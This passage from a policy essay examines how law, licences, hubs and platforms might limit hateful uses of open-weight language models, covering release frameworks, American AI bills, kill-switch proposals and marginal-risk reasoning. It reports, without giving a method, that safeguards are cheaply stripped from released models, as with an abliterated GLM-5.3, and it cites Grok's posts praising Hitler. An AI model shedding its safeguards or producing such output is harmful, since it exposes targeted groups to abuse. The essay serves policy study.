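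The Munich reasoning, if applied to hate speech, would cover only text that a model had memorised. Users of /pol/ paste some slogans and passages thousands of times, and GPT-4chan could probably reproduce a few of them. A German prosecutor could therefore argue that the weights are data storage containing those passages, as the Criminal Code requires. But most of the bots' posts were new text in the style of the board, so the weights did not contain them in the sense that mattered to the Munich court.

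The argument would also apply to too many models. Any large model has probably memorised some Nazi slogans and passages from *Mein Kampf*, because its pretraining data includes historians' quotations of them. If a few memorised passages made a file illegal, Llama and Qwen would be as illegal as GPT-4chan. A court could avoid this by considering the developer's purpose, but it would then be judging the file as a tool rather than as content. German courts also cannot extend a criminal offence by analogy, whereas the Munich judges were applying a copyright rule that they said should be read broadly.

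Another part of the *GEMA* judgment may be more useful. The court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because it controlled the system and the questions were simple. It added that a user who had provoked the output could be responsible instead. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, and both cases are about copyright.

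If courts treated hateful output in the same way, the operator of GPT-4chan's website would be responsible for the racial slur the model generated in reply to one of Cramer's ordinary tweets, and a user who asked an unrestricted model for a racist pamphlet would be responsible for the pamphlet. A court could reach either result without deciding what the weights contain. This rule applies only when someone has run the model and produced a text, so a person who only uploaded the file would not be responsible.

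## Proposals to limit the release and spread of open-weight models

Most existing law applies only after somebody has run a model and published its output. Many proposals from 2026 would apply earlier, to the developers who release weights or the companies that distribute them. The proposals' backers worry mainly about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control, so few of the proposals would have covered a small model like GPT-4chan.

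### Trying to break a model before releasing it

Developers usually test a model by asking it questions, which shows how it behaves as released. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer of an open-weight model should also try retraining it on harmful material or editing its weights, because other people will. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism proposed that developers publish the results of such tests, and that they restrict or withhold a highly capable model if the tests show that its safeguards can be removed. Withholding the model would cost the developer far more than the tests, which Tech Against Terrorism thought a competent team could finish in a few weeks.

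Any fluent model can write hateful text once its safeguards are removed, so a rule against releasing models that can do this would end the release of open-weight language models. Tech Against Terrorism supports open weights in general and would hold back only the most capable models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, build the same kind of test into a longer procedure. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. A developer following their framework would sort each model into one of three zones:

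- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if others strip out the safeguards or retrain the model for harm, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or keeps it hosted while deciding.
- **Red:** the developer holds the model back.

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile retraining, and how well society could cope. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together pose more danger than society can absorb. The framework doesn't quantify any of this, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

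The framework's red lines include "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation", which is closer to the problem of division than anything in the American bills. But it covers only models near the frontier of AI capability and recommends lighter measures, such as simplified tests, for models well below it. That makes sense for biology but less for persuasion, because in the British experiments on political persuasion, extra training made a version of Llama with eight billion weights as persuasive as GPT-4o.

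GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release. Selected security companies tested the model first, then Z.ai offered it more widely as a hosted service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai issued its release statement on 14 August 2026, and by 31 August Abliteration was selling a version that rarely refuses requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

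Staged release may still have been worthwhile, because security companies can use a head start to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers get the same tool. It would do much less against hate, because the people targeted by a racist pamphlet can't be protected in advance in the same way.

### What the American bills cover

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. It told agencies to decide which models to cover by measuring how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would do the testing. A draft bill from the same week would have given the office $300 million, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*.

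Members of Congress have since proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law as of early December 2026.

| Bill | Backers | Who would test models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
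| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for a model's unintended actions |

The summaries of these bills do not mention hate speech or social division. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, which defined catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury and property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic has also offered lawmakers a draft. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing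 over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control.

Small models would also escape because of their size. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² operations:

10²⁶ / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 6,700

GPT-J would therefore have needed about 6,700 times as much computing to qualify, and even the largest Llama 3.1 model falls short. The July bill also had tests based on a company's revenue and spending, and one of its sponsors said it focused on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill may set different limits. Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR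 Act, carried by Targeted News Service, also describes it as oversight of the most advanced AI.

High thresholds in a law about catastrophes spare hobbyists and universities from paperwork. If the thresholds were low enough to cover a copy of GPT-4chan, they would also cover nearly every published language model.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act concerns a model's unintended actions against other people. It might apply to Grok's posts praising Hitler in July 2025, which xAI had not intended, but a court would have to accept that an offensive post is an action against other people. The rule would fit Gab's Arya even less well, because Gab asked for the opinions that Arya expresses.

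Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could limit open release without mentioning it. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Developers cannot shut off copies on other people's computers, so if the requirement applied to those copies, developers could not legally publish the weights of the models the bill covers.

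Binding rules have support outside Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate in September asking for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. They also asked Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. They based their case mainly on catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to their demands, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

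### The House report on Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. They made twelve recommendations, including that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

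These measures would apply to the companies that run models, and would burden firms that have come to rely on those models. Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimates that replacing one such model could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairs had acknowledged the models' appeal, citing lower costs and greater customization, in a letter to DoorDash published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

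The chairs' main concerns are security and dependence on China. The select committee had earlier accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of covertly slanting its answers towards Communist Party propaganda, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That complaint is about political content, but a ban based on a model's nationality would not apply to a hateful model made in America or to someone running an unrestricted version of Alibaba's Qwen at home. The report's call for an American open-weight programme would even add to the supply of models that people can alter.

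The bill of materials is a more promising idea than the ban. Outsiders still don't know which models Gab and Uncensored AI use, so they don't know which developer or supplier to complain to. Requiring companies to name the models they use would solve this at little expense, but Congress would have to extend the requirement well beyond federal suppliers.

### Licence terms

A developer can forbid hateful uses in the licence that comes with the weights. Meta's rules for Llama prohibit harassment and disinformation, and CopyCop's fake newspapers spread disinformation. But EleutherAI released GPT-J under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions, so Kilcher could train the model on /pol/ without breaking its terms. Alibaba has used the same licence for many versions of Qwen. Many open-source developers reject restrictions on use, partly on principle and partly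 because software with dozens of different bans is hard to combine.

Enforcement is difficult even where a licence bans hateful uses. A developer such as Meta would have to identify the user, find a court with power over that person and persuade the court that the licence is binding. In the United States, copyright may not protect weights, because an algorithm sets them. There appears to be no public case of a developer suing someone for spreading hate with an open-weight model. Suing costs money, and the developer would gain little from winning.

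Asking a hub to remove a file costs less than a lawsuit, and the hub may act without waiting for a court to settle these questions. But Tse and colleagues point out that the original restrictions often disappear when someone alters a model and uploads it again, so a person who downloads the new version may never see them. Licences are therefore more useful against a company such as Gab, which has a known owner and business partners, than against an anonymous user or a network in Moscow.

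### Duties on hubs and inference providers

Tse and colleagues see model hubs as the natural place for controls such as identity checks and monitoring once weights have been released. They also cite a Chinese standards body that wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and state which uses they prohibit.

Hugging Face could act against a small hateful model more easily than any regulator of frontier AI could, but it would have a great many files to check. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models on the site that derive from Qwen alone. A published method for detecting tampering takes about 13 minutes per model on one high-end chip. If a test for abuse in reply to harmless prompts took as long, checking all of the Qwen derivatives would require:

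100,000 × 13 minutes ≈ 21,700 hours

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $65,000, which Hugging Face could afford. Dealing with the results would cost more. If the test flagged only 1% of the models, people would have to review 1,000 of them, and some owners would appeal. A small hub run by volunteers might close rather than take on this work.

A legal duty on hubs could stop a banned model from moving to another hub in the same country, but it would not cover file-sharing networks or hubs abroad.

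Inference providers could check who their customers are and what they plan to do. Tech Against Terrorism wants such checks for customers who run unrestricted models on a large scale. These checks would suit cyberattacks, which can take a lot of computing, better than propaganda or threats, which take very little. CopyCop had published about 19,000 articles by March 2024. If each article was 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long and a provider charged ten cents per million tokens, generating them all would have cost about two dollars. A few hundred threats would cost less than a cent. A provider that investigated only its biggest customers would therefore miss both the articles and the threats.

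Checking every customer would catch more, but ordinary users would have to give identity documents to companies that might lose them. Monitoring what customers write would take away the confidentiality that leads many of them to use such services. Someone with a good laptop could avoid both the checks and the monitoring by running a small model at home.

### Liability for people who alter models

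Liability would fall on the person who does most to make a model hateful. Someone who fine-tuned a model for a harassment campaign, for example, could have to compensate the victims. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Making anyone who alters a model liable for whatever others do with it would be a mistake. It would deter people who adapt models for small languages or remove excessive refusals for security research. Most of the known makers of unrestricted models have published only one and are probably hobbyists who could not pay large damages.

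A rule that applied only to people who meant to help with a particular wrong, such as threats, would be fairer but would cover fewer people. Kilcher used his own name and would have been easy to sue, but his model had no particular victim, and most of what it wrote was lawful in the United States. The makers of its successors often use pseudonyms, which makes them harder to sue.

### The case for publishing weights

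Tse and colleagues, whose employers include a company that publishes model weights as its business, list other benefits of open release besides privacy and help for speakers of small languages. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims, and researchers with less money can build on existing work. More firms can also compete, which keeps a few companies or countries from deciding how everyone else uses AI.

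Some research on hateful models also depends on open weights. The experiments that traced political shifts to particular neurons, and those that steered models away from toxic text, required access to the models' internal activity, which no company offers through an ordinary chatbot.

Open-weight models also protect people against political slant by making them less dependent on a few firms. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, and everyone who used Grok got the new version. A newspaper that runs its own copy of a model can keep the old version, examine it for bias or switch to another model.

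In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open weights. It judged them by their *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = harm possible with the open model − harm possible with what is already available

Hosted models and ordinary tools such as search engines are already available. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government keep watching for new risks and prepare to act if they appeared.

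By this test, publishing another general-purpose model adds almost nothing to the supply of hateful text, because thousands of unrestricted models can already write it. Kilcher used the same reasoning to defend releasing GPT-4chan.

A weakness of this test is that each release becomes part of what is already available, so the next one also seems to add very little risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can build up even if every release looks acceptable on its own. If each of 20 releases raised the risk by 2%, for instance, the total would rise by almost half (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). Detecting that rise would require comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, rather than with the latest model.

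The arguments for openness are also much stronger for general models than for models trained to be hateful. Blocking GPT-4chan did not stop anyone from adapting GPT-J for a language with few speakers. A hub can therefore reject a model like GPT-4chan and still keep most of the benefits of open weights.

### Who would decide what is divisive

A government that could ban "divisive" models could use the power against its critics. China's 2023 rules for public chatbots prohibit content that promotes ethnic hatred, but also content that undermines national unity or damages the country's image. A model that produced criticism of the treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's far west, could break the rules even if its output opposed all hatred.

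Democracies also disagree about which opinions are dangerous. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", and in the order he described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Another president might consider opposition to diversity programmes more divisive. The order covers only what the government buys, but a ban on publishing models would give the same kind of judgement far more force.

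The problem would remain even if officials acted in good faith. Annotators in the POLAR project often disagreed about which texts were polarising. Protest movements often divide the public, at least at first. A model trained on the speeches of suffragettes or anti-apartheid campaigners might well score as hostile to the authorities of the time.

This objection is weaker against narrower rules. A ban on using a model to send threats applies to anyone who sends them, whatever their politics. Hubs that remove hateful models under their own policies also have less power than a government, because a model's owner can publish it elsewhere. But if a few large hubs all followed the same policy, they could make a lawful model very hard to find.

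### Acting on posts and readers instead

Platforms can reduce the harm without knowing whether a model wrote a post, or which one. The simplest method is to limit how often an account can post. Kilcher's ten bots wrote about 15,000 posts in a day. If 4chan had allowed 50 posts a day for each $20 pass, he would have needed 300 passes, at a cost of $6,000. Some very active human users would also have reached the limit. An operator with thousands of accounts could stay below it by posting slowly from each one, so a limit works better against high-volume abuse than against a slow influence operation.

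Platforms could make it harder to open those accounts by verifying who owns them. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to check the identities of people who posted comments. Its Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. Hackers had stolen the personal data of about 35 million users from a Korean internet company the year before. Verification is also dangerous for people who need anonymity, such as dissidents or victims of domestic violence. A milder check, such as requiring a separate phone number for each account, would make bots more expensive to run without revealing anyone's identity to other users.

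Moderators can also remove threats and suspend accounts. This takes many people who know the local language and politics, and they will misjudge some veiled remarks. The companies that run platforms also have to be willing to do it. Outside pressure matters more when the same company owns the platform and the chatbot, as with X and Grok.

Changing the ranking of posts is gentler than removing them, because everything stays online. In the 2024 experiment on X, it made people slightly warmer towards the other party. But somebody still has to choose which posts to push down, and readers may never find out that this has happened. Letting users turn the filter on themselves would reduce the danger of hidden censorship, though the people who most enjoy hostile posts would probably leave it off.

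Supporting the people under attack requires the least agreement about what counts as hateful. A platform can let someone block all messages from strangers for a week, or let a friend read the messages first and save the threats as evidence for the police. Advice services can help victims find a lawyer. These measures still work when the abuser runs a private copy of a model that no developer or hub can control. But they don't remove abuse that other people can see, and they give the victim more work.
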